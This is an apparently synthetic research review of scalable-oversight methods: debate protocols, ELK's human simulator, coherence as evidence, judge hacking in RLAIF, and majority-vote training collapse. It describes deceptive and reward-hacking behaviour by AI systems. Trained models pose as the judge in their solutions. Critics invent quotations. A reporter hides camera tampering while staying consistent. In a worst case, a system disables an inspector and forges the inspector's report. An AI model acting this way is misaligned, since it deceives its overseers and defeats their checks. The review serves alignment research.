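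Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support her claim, when in fact no majority does. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support then don't support it, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of finding one of these if he picks a paper at random from her count. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single bad paper could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. He can instead win immediately by pointing out how fragile the argument is. For other kinds of argument, Bob may need to check some subclaims more often than others, and he can calculate the right odds from the structure of the argument.

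Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, or even how likely each one is to be false, so the protocol doesn't need the estimator that nobody knew how to construct. This also leads to two stronger guarantees. The protocol works for each individual question, while the older one worked only on average. And each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

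The number of debates needed still depends on *ρ* and on the number of levels, *d*. If Alice lies, a single debate catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With *ρ* equal to 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing the lie. That's a lot of debates for one question, but if each claim has 99 subclaims, checking the entire argument would mean checking about 9.5 billion claims.

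The new protocol covers exactly the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so it still rejects long chains of reasoning. Li and colleagues prove that a cleverer design of the same kind couldn't do much better. If the only way to use human judgement is to ask for verdicts on individual claims, then finding the flaw reliably takes on the order of *ρ*ᵈ verdicts, even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument. This negative result is useful because it suggests that researchers should question the framework's assumptions instead of looking for better rules within it. They could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which the new protocol mostly ignores. They could also try to learn more about how human judgement works than its verdicts reveal, though nobody can inspect it directly, as they could a program's code.

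### How often does the problem come up?

These theorems show what debaters can do with stable arguments, but not how often debaters will have them. Beth Barnes made this objection in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but said it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Her original concern was how to accept complicated honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones. It was always possible to reject both. She said the new protocol didn't solve the examples in her 2020 post.

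Irving agreed with her, and the post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, thought people might reasonably change their minds if they hadn't realised that false arguments could be handled this way. Both points seem right. The protocol reduces the danger that a model will benefit from obfuscation, but nobody knows how many true answers it would also reject.

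Barnes sees two reasons to hope that debate can cope with obfuscated arguments. First, such arguments may be rare, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. She suspects that the honest debaters in her own experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But there are probably exceptions. For example, if a model has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation, its reasons for choosing a word may be spread over thousands of examples. Second, there may be a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would have known where to look for a flaw.

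Experiments with language models have produced very little evidence about obfuscated arguments. The clearest cases come from people arguing about physics in 2020. In most of the later experiments with models, a quotation or a single objection could settle the matter, so an argument with an untraceable flaw had little chance to appear. Irving thinks these experiments have been too underpowered to detect the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists what still has to be in place before developers could rely on debate, including a debate protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

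Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate. Small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, debated answers to questions about long passages, and a stronger model stood in for the human judge. The training mostly failed. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover barely changed from its starting point, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

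Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what ordinary training can learn, and say small models aren't the whole explanation. Their experiment can't really separate the two, because their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and training it for 120 rounds took four days. They also trained the estimator to match the stronger model's verdicts on individual subclaims, whereas the protocol rewards the estimator only through the debate. They acknowledge that they kept the debates shallow, built no test with hidden flaws and didn't measure obfuscation. So the study shows the protocol is hard to train with small models, but gives no evidence about how often models would obfuscate or whether the protocol would stop them.

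A better test would need arguments long enough to hide a flaw. Barnes recommends well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and testing whether they reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether they beat a baseline by a significant margin. Pfau suggests asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible to the debaters but not to the judge. A dishonest debater could then present a different valid proof, and the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. It isn't obvious what independent evidence for that choice would look like, so this task is a good way to find out how often stable arguments exist.

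## Can a set of answers be consistent throughout and still false?

An obfuscated argument has at least one false step, even if nobody can find it. But a set of answers can also be false without containing any contradiction. Suppose a model dates every event in history one year too late. Its answers about the order of events, the length of each war, and each king's age at death are still correct. Comparing its dates with one another won't expose the mistake, but one correct date from another source would.

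Consistent answers can also be false on real data. In a study by Wen and colleagues, people guessed bloggers' genders. Their answers never contradicted one another, but on the training set they were right only 53.8% of the time, little better than chance.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system whose false answers would be especially hard to catch, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People then choose plans whose predicted videos look good. But a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A person watching the video wouldn't know, though the predictor must represent the swap or the tampering somehow in order to predict the video correctly.

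The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

- The **direct translator** converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and reports that.

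When a thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is there, the camera works and no thief got in. The human simulator's answers are consistent with each other because a sensible person's beliefs are, so they would satisfy the CCS loss as well as true answers would. If the people labelling the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator does, because it copies those mistakes.

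### Checks that a human simulator can pass

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would always favour the direct translator. They tested each idea by trying to describe a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail.

| Idea | Why it might expose a human simulator | How a bad reporter could survive |
|---|---|---|
| A person tampers with the vault, then labels the result | The person knows about a trick that an observer would miss | It simulates someone who checks for every trick people could think of, and misses only those beyond human understanding |
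| AI assistants, perhaps trained by debate, teach people more about the world | People can label harder cases | The predictor may learn things that would take far more computation to explain to people |
| Favour simple reporters | A human simulator needs a whole model of human beliefs | That model has a fixed size, while translation gets more complex as the predictor grows |
| Favour fast reporters | A translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Searching a huge predictor may take longer than simulating a person |
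| Favour reporters that don't need the finished video | A human simulator has to know what the person will see | It can answer "safe" as soon as it knows that the thief has fooled the camera for good |
| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | A human simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | It can memorise what its own predictor looks like and answer nonsensically with any other |
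| Compare answers across many situations | A human simulator treats each situation separately | It can adjust its answers until they look consistent |

The row about AI assistants matters most for debate. Christiano and colleagues assume that debate works as well as anyone could hope and still find a failure, because the reporter can simulate a person who has heard all the debates.

Comparing answers across situations comes closest to cross-examination. Suppose a harmless-looking action, such as reading one memory location over and over, helps to corrupt the camera. After this action, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a genuine defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know what the action does thinks tampering and a genuine defence are equally likely explanations for the diamond looking safe. Over many cases,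 the human simulator therefore reports each a quarter of the time, and almost never both together. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about 6% of the time, so this pattern is suspicious, and the direct translator's reports don't show it.

A more sophisticated reporter could start from what a person would believe, look for patterns like this one and adjust its answers to remove them. To do so, it has to know in which direction the person is wrong. It might learn that from a world model only twice as large as the person's, even if the predictor's is a trillion times as large. Looking consistent would then take less computation than translating honestly. Questioning isolated copies wouldn't produce contradictions either, because all the copies would base their answers on the same simulated person.

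A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video, then describe that world. Its answers would vary, and each would be part of a complete and consistent story.

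These are worst cases and may never come up. Christiano and colleagues call their argument about the consistency game "very far from watertight", and think some check may exist that makes honesty much easier. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some method could work even in the worst case.

### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers debated this question long before AI systems existed. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. A standard objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, is that for any coherent system of beliefs, there may be others that are just as coherent but incompatible with it. If coherence were enough, all of them would be justified.

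Most coherentists respond by giving some beliefs a head start, such as those close to experience. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis compared these to witnesses who aren't very reliable but independently tell the same story. Probability theory shows when their agreement counts. Let *A* be a claim, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be two witnesses' reports that it is true. If the witnesses are independent, then

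$$\frac{P(A\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid A)}{P(E_2\mid \neg A)}$$

where ¬*A* means that the claim is false. Each of the last two fractions measures how much likelier a report is if the claim is true.

Suppose two witnesses independently answer a yes-or-no question with even odds, and each is right 60% of the time. Both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 36 out of 52 cases, or 69%. If one witness copies the other, the agreed answer is right only 60% of the time.

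| How often one witness copies the other | How often they agree | How often an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52% | 69% |
| Half the time | 76% | 63% |
| 80% of the time | 90% | 61% |
| Always | 100% | 60% |

Agreement is the weakest evidence when it comes from the witnesses who agree most often. If ten independent witnesses who are each right 60% of the time all give the same answer, that answer is right 98% of the time, compared with 60% for ten copies of one witness.

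Independent witnesses must also be somewhat reliable. A witness who guesses has a fraction of 1, so multiplying in any number of such witnesses leaves the result unchanged. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independent witnesses needed no credibility of their own. Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 proved him wrong under the standard definitions, although Huemer later doubted those definitions.

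Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two stories is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and fairly reliable and everything else is equal. In an invented example of how Bovens and Hartmann's proof works, three independent witnesses report one claim each, and each of two possible stories has a 5% chance beforehand of being entirely true. A good witness is ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a poor witness is twice as likely.

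| Story | Chances beforehand if it isn't entirely true | Chance it is entirely true, good witnesses | Same, poor witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% that all three claims are false, 15% that exactly one is | 76% | 22% |
| B | 95% that exactly two claims are false | 84% | 17% |

Story B is more likely to be true if the witnesses are reliable, and story A is more likely if they are unreliable. A coherence score depends only on the stories, so it ranks them the same way in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.

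This bears on ICM because its mutual predictability is close to a numerical version of Lewis's definition of coherence, in which each statement in a set is more probable given all the others. The theorems are about witnesses rather than labels, but they give a reason to doubt that the labelling with the best score is always the most likely to be true. Coherence can still be useful evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost every established measure of coherence, most cases of higher coherence were also cases of higher probability.

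### How many witnesses is one model?

CCS and ICM take all their labels from a single model. If the model marks 1,000 maths solutions and all the marks fit together, that is closer to one witness telling a long, consistent story than to 1,000 witnesses agreeing. If the model has learned a typical teacher's mistakes, those mistakes will appear throughout its marks.

Coherence can still improve a single model's answers, because some errors are random. A model that has learned a rule but misapplies it at random 10% of the time should do better when its answers have to fit together, which is probably part of the reason ICM works. But coherence can't correct an error in the rule itself. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors repeated in every sample stay as common or become more common. The errors that coherence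 can remove are therefore the ones that larger models make less often anyway.

Other models could serve as extra witnesses if they made different mistakes. Lewis pointed out that false stories can differ in many ways, so it would be a strange coincidence for two independent liars to tell the same one. Suppose a question has 101 equally likely answers, and two witnesses are each right only 10% of the time. If they spread their wrong answers evenly over the other 100, an answer they agree on is right 55% of the time. If every wrong witness gives the same wrong answer, an agreed answer is right about 1% of the time, so their agreement is a reason to disbelieve them.

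Language models often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Better models may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors than weak ones do.

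Combining models from different developers has given uneven results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same developer. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), model judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider, and combining frontier models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information. Consensus can be valuable when models make different errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among independently trained models can select correct answers better than process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution.

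### Does the truth come free?

Optimists reply that a lie gets harder to keep up as the number of questions grows, while an honest system only has to report what it knows. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, argues that facts are connected in ways we don't know about, so a perfect lie is very hard to tell. For example, the model that dates everything a year late has to put people born on 29 February into years that have no such day. It could move the leap years too, but then they would no longer be divisible by four.

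The argument depends on what the examiner knows. In a later essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky imagines picking up a pebble from a driveway and telling a geologist that it came from a beach. The geologist might notice that it has the wrong shape. But a real geologist commented that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so they couldn't tell the difference.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether ordinary training gives truth an advantage. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some versions of the training text the errors were random. In others, a single false rule produced all the errors on each type of problem. The main measure was

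$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

where the sum covers every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model with no preference scores 50%. The more common method compares the correct solution with just one wrong one, and this can mislead. If a model gives half its probability to wrong solutions but spreads it over ten of them, the correct solution beats each one by ten to one, although the model doesn't favour truth at all.

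When errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59.0% of comparisons. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it did so in 49.3%, after correcting for solution length. Models with up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results, at about 55–57% for random errors and 50% for the false rule. When the false rule was more common than the truth, the models preferred the false solution, in 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the text and in 90% when it made up 80%.

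One false rule did lose to the truth, which scored 55.6%. That rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution and left the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

This is a hard test for the optimists because each problem stood alone, so little else in the text depended on which solution was right, whereas real facts have more connections. In a variant with chained verification, the models did better against a consistent false rule, as the optimists would predict, but Krestnikov hasn't yet scored that variant with the stricter measure. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

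*Believe It or Not* (2025) used larger models and more natural text, and planted false facts in the models by training them on invented documents. The models believed a false fact more strongly when the documents were more consistent with the invented background and stated the fact more directly. The realism of the documents and the credibility of their supposed sources mattered much less.

The optimists' argument is strongest in mathematics, where a false rule soon conflicts with arithmetic. Someone who thinks that 2 × (3 + 4) equals 2 × 3 + 4 gets 10, and can find the mistake by adding 3 and 4 before multiplying. The argument is weakest against a human simulator, which doesn't have to invent a false world because people have already built a system of beliefs and removed many of its contradictions. Christiano and colleagues point out that a good predictor needs an accurate model of people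 anyway. The reporter may be able to reuse that model, which would make the false story almost as easy to produce as the truth.

### A flaw nobody can find, or no flaw to find

A coherent false system looks much like an obfuscated argument to a judge, because every piece the judge checks seems fine even though the whole is wrong. But more searching helps only with the obfuscated argument, since a coherent system has no inconsistency to find.

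| | Obfuscated argument | Coherent false system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | A few false steps among many | A false assumption that shapes all the answers |
| What unlimited checking for errors and contradictions would find | The false steps | Possibly nothing |
| What would help | A way to find the flaw, or a protocol that doesn't require finding it | A fact from outside the system |

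The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a set of answers may pass every check anyone has run and still contain a contradiction. ICM, for example, checks its maths labels only against a rule about conflicting final answers. If the labels rest on a false rule of algebra, a good cross-examiner could expose that rule as false. It therefore makes sense to search for contradictions before concluding there are none.

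When the answers contain no contradictions, the supervisor needs an outside fact that a false set of answers would get wrong. Twenty solutions that a person has graded correctly can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because both would give the same twenty grades. The supervisor needs cases that people would get wrong but where somebody has found out the truth another way. For a forecast, the supervisor can wait for the outcome. For the vault, somebody can go and look at the diamond, although Christiano and colleagues worry that in the worst case a capable enough system could incapacitate the inspector and write the inspector's report itself.

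They advise training many different reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm when a person would have seen nothing wrong is probably not simulating that person, so it deserves attention even if all the others disagree. This reasoning fails if developers have trained the reporters to raise alarms, or to differ from one another for the sake of it.

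## What happens when a model is trained to score well on each signal?

A judge or a consistency check can be accurate on a model's current answers and still be a poor training reward. Training makes the model produce more of whatever scores well, including kinds of wrong answers that were previously too rare to affect the signal's measured accuracy.

Suppose a model's attempts at a hard maths problem come in three kinds. Correct solutions make up 28%, and the judge accepts 80% of them. Ordinary wrong solutions make up 70%, and the judge accepts 10% of them. The last 2% are wrong but contain a phrase that always convinces the judge, such as "by a well-known identity". Overall, the judge is right about 85% of the time. In the idealised RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analysed, training multiplies the frequency of each kind by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is its acceptance rate and *β* is the strength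 of the training, then rescales the frequencies so they add up to 100%.

| *β* | Solutions that are right | Solutions the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 31% |
| 5 | 79% | 79% |
| 10 | 65% | 87% |
| 20 | 20% | 96% |

Training improves accuracy at first, because right solutions score much better than ordinary wrong ones. Once the ordinary wrong ones are almost gone, the model can raise its score only by replacing right solutions with the convincing phrase. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect when accuracy starts to fall.

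### Training against a judge, with and without a critic

A Google DeepMind team found this pattern in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human raters. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

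In the baseline, Alice writes a solution, the judge votes on it eight times, and her reward is the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, Bob writes a critique before the judge votes, and his reward is the share of votes against Alice. The same model plays Alice and Bob. Earlier debate training, such as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), assigned each debater an answer to defend, and the assigned answer was wrong half the time. Here Alice chooses her own answer, so training can improve the answers. One comparison run rewarded Alice for matching the correct answers, but all other runs used them only to measure results.

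| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge who has read a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. It also kept the judge reliable for much longer than in the baseline, where the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily.

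The two-point lead at the peak is less certain than the difference in what happened afterwards. The team compared three baseline runs with four debate runs and calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. But comparing peaks also makes the baseline look better than it might in practice, because a developer without correct answers couldn't identify its peak and might train well past it.

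In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments in her solutions that posed as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate version, Alice didn't develop these tricks, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

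Tricks like these also carry over easily to new problems. When the team trained models on only a fifth of the problems, those rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had trained on. Models rewarded by the judge showed a much smaller drop in reward. The team suggests that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on any problem.

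Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps reduced her peak accuracy.

### The critic attacks the judge too

Debate worked only after the team limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs his critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured length, and Bob won almost every debate. The team then penalised critiques that exceeded a word limit, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. However, Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

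Even with the limit, Bob didn't become honest. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more reward by defeating Alice, and late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps she had really skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and used capital letters for emphasis.

The blog post of the same title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explains why the team can tolerate some of this. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer from the debate. Bob is like a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This reasoning holds as long as wrong solutions are easier to attack than right ones. If Bob could defeat both equally often, Alice's reward would contain no information about correctness.

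The team came closer to that situation when it weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed constantly, inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem, and he easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached without a reply. With the normal judge, a reply did not help, much as Elasky and colleagues had found with untrained debaters.

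The judge may also limit how much Bob can help. When the team rewarded Bob for classifying solutions correctly, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

### Why a similar experiment had a worse outcome

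Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on maths with a weaker judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their model's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this hacking got worse during training.

The DeepMind team points to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of their problems and easily check the solutions. The DeepMind team thinks this is why they handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words. If a critic can already find most of the real errors, inventing false ones may be its main way to win more often. The DeepMind experiment used harder problems and more capable models, so both players still had real skills to learn.

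This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the experiments differed in several ways. Their results are also more similar than they first appear. DeepMind's critic hacked the judge too, until the team limited the length of its critiques. Accuracy can also rise despite a dishonest critic, because this kind of training usually compares several attempts at the same problem. If spurious objections halve every score, correct solutions still score higher than wrong ones.

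It's unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training in 2026 by sampling 50 solutions to each question and favouring those that the judge scored highest. On programming questions, this lowered accuracy. Adding an untrained critic removed the problem, and selecting the most effective critiques as well made no detectable difference. But in DeepMind's preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, so that team considers it essential to train both players together.

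Part of the disagreement may come from Arcadia Alignment's method, which tested only 28 questions and can't show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on the next. A trained critic may be most useful against such tricks.

### Does a better judge slow the decay?

The DeepMind team says that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether hacking depends on this gap in ability or only on the judge's quality. Wang trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems with eight judges and no critic, in 12 pairings of model and judge.

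The judges accepted more answers as training went on in all 11 pairings where Wang tracked this, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. A strong judge accepted one solution in which the model correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Training on correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges seem to be the reason it didn't improve when they supplied the training signal. The smaller model made no clear gain even with correct answers, so its results are weaker evidence about the judges.

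Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training. The best one, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, accepted about half of all wrong answers, while the others accepted 76–99%. The gap in ability between the judge and the model being trained did not explain how quickly the judge was fooled. In a comparison Wang had planned in advance, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over the small model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. If the gap determined the speed, the first judge should have lasted at least as long, but the small model fooled it 3.5 times sooner.

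This suggests that developers should use the best judge they have and not assume that a judge is safe because it is stronger than the model. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they trained, so the study provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the model.

### Training on a majority vote

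The best-studied judge-free reward is a majority vote, although researchers have also trained models on peer prediction scores. With majority voting, the model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Because the model produces its own labels, training can reinforce a wrong answer if it is the most common one.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe how this works. If the most common answer has a share *p* of the votes, one idealised round of training changes it to

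$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{wp}{wp+(1-p)}$$

where *w* is greater than 1 and reflects the strength of the training. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question give the same wrong number and 35% give the right one. If *w* is 2, the wrong number's share rises to 57% after one round and 96% after five, while the right number's share falls below 3%.

Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that if the same answer stays in the lead and its share keeps growing, that share approaches 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, and both proofs hold whether or not the answer is right.

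The method can still work well for a while, because a model's most common answer is often correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way. On two sets of problems, its best accuracy matched that of a model trained on correct answers. On a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 training steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the highest possible reward because every attempt agrees.

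The damage doesn't always go that far. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models whose maths performance had collapsed under majority voting did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge. It suggests that the models still reasoned in an orderly way but gave the same wrong final answer across attempts.

Careful tuning seems only to delay the collapse. He et al. tried five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps. The number of training problems mattered more. Training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse within 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. With few problems, the model can settle on an answer to each one without changing much else. Even when almost all of its initial majority answers to 32 problems were wrong, its accuracy on other tests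 improved, though it stayed wrong on those problems.

### Wrong answers that lock in one at a time

A model can also become fixed on wrong answers to particular questions while its average accuracy rises. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through training. Across three models and two sets of problems, the models got worse at 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before. Most of the gain in average accuracy came from more reliable answers to problems the models already often got right.

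The most striking case is harder to interpret. A small Llama model got worse at 53.8% of the problems in one test set, yet its reported accuracy on that set rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. That rise would be surprising if the model had gone from mostly right to mostly wrong on all those problems. Many of the declines may have been smaller than that, or the reported accuracy may come from an earlier point in training.

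Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, found that chance in the first few rounds of sampling can decide which of two close answers wins. Once an answer had reached 95% of the votes, no other answer overtook it in any of the 1,792 cases they followed. Their forecast, made before training, predicted the winner better than a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards. However, it can't show whether the winning answer is true.

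Several changes slow the process:

- Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed during training. This made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. ICM also labels its data before fine-tuning begins, so these collapses are weak evidence against it.
- They also trained on the third of the problems where the original model agreed with itself most, which delayed the collapse considerably.
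- Lin and colleagues reduced the reward on unstable questions and gave a small reward to popular minority answers. This cut the share of problems at which the Llama model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.
- Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, added a bonus for rare answers. It kept more correct answers among the samples but made the model less accurate on a single try.

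Hwang and Hwang prove that a bonus treating all answers alike can't change their order. The bonus can therefore keep a correct minority answer available, but something else has to identify that answer as correct.

### Warning signs and opponents

Majority-vote training gives the clearer warnings. Lin and colleagues measure the flip rate, the share of questions whose most common answer changes from one training step to the next. It can be measured without knowing the correct answers, and it falls before accuracy does. In the Llama model, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after the rate had collapsed. Total collapse of the model is even easier to spot, because the reward jumps suddenly and the model gives the same answer to unrelated questions.

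The flip rate also falls when a model settles on correct answers, so it shows when answers are locking in but not which ones are wrong. Shafayat and colleagues stopped training at nearly the best moment by using correct answers for 1% of their problems. Another indicator, proposed by He and colleagues, is the step at which a model collapses. They say it needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as reward accuracy falling below 1%, and measuring reward accuracy means comparing the model's rewards with those that correct answers would give.

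Judge hacking has no equally simple warning sign, because reward also rises when training succeeds. In the DeepMind experiment, a supervisor could have noticed the judge's evaluations getting shorter, or read the solutions and found Alice posing as the judge. The example from Wang's study would be harder to catch, because it looks like an ordinary solution with one wrong sum. For tasks without known answers, the DeepMind team suggests checking results with a more powerful judge that isn't used in training.

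An opposing critic can slow judge hacking, at least on maths problems and with limits on what it writes. It can't slow the hacking of a pure majority vote, because there is no judge to act on its objections. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, methods such as Lin and colleagues' reduce the self-reinforcement but still base the reward on the model's own answers.

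*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before training reinforces it. In a study by He and colleagues, a model checked its own solutions to puzzles that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered, and accuracy on the puzzles kept rising. Checking such a puzzle only takes arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to tasks where checking an answer is as hard as finding it.

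## What do experiments that put the two approaches on the same task show?

No published study appears to have run CCS, ICM or a similar method on the same data as debate before a judge. Researchers in the two areas also use different baselines. Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, as does *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, whereas Wen and colleagues compare ICM with training on correct answers. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that compare a judge-free score with a lone judge, or a simple vote with a discussion.

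### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a way to get honest reports from people, such as crowd workers, when nobody can check what they say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question independently. Another model, the expert, then tries to predict what one of them, Bob, wrote. It does this once without seeing Alice's answer and once after reading it. Alice's score is

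$$\log P(\text{Bob's answer}\mid\text{Alice's answer})-\log P(\text{Bob's answer})$$

so she earns points if her answer makes Bob's easier to predict. Every model takes both roles in turn. The expert doesn't rate the answers or need to know which one is right. It only gives a probability to text that Bob has already written, and its prompt includes three earlier questions to show how Alice and Bob tend to answer.

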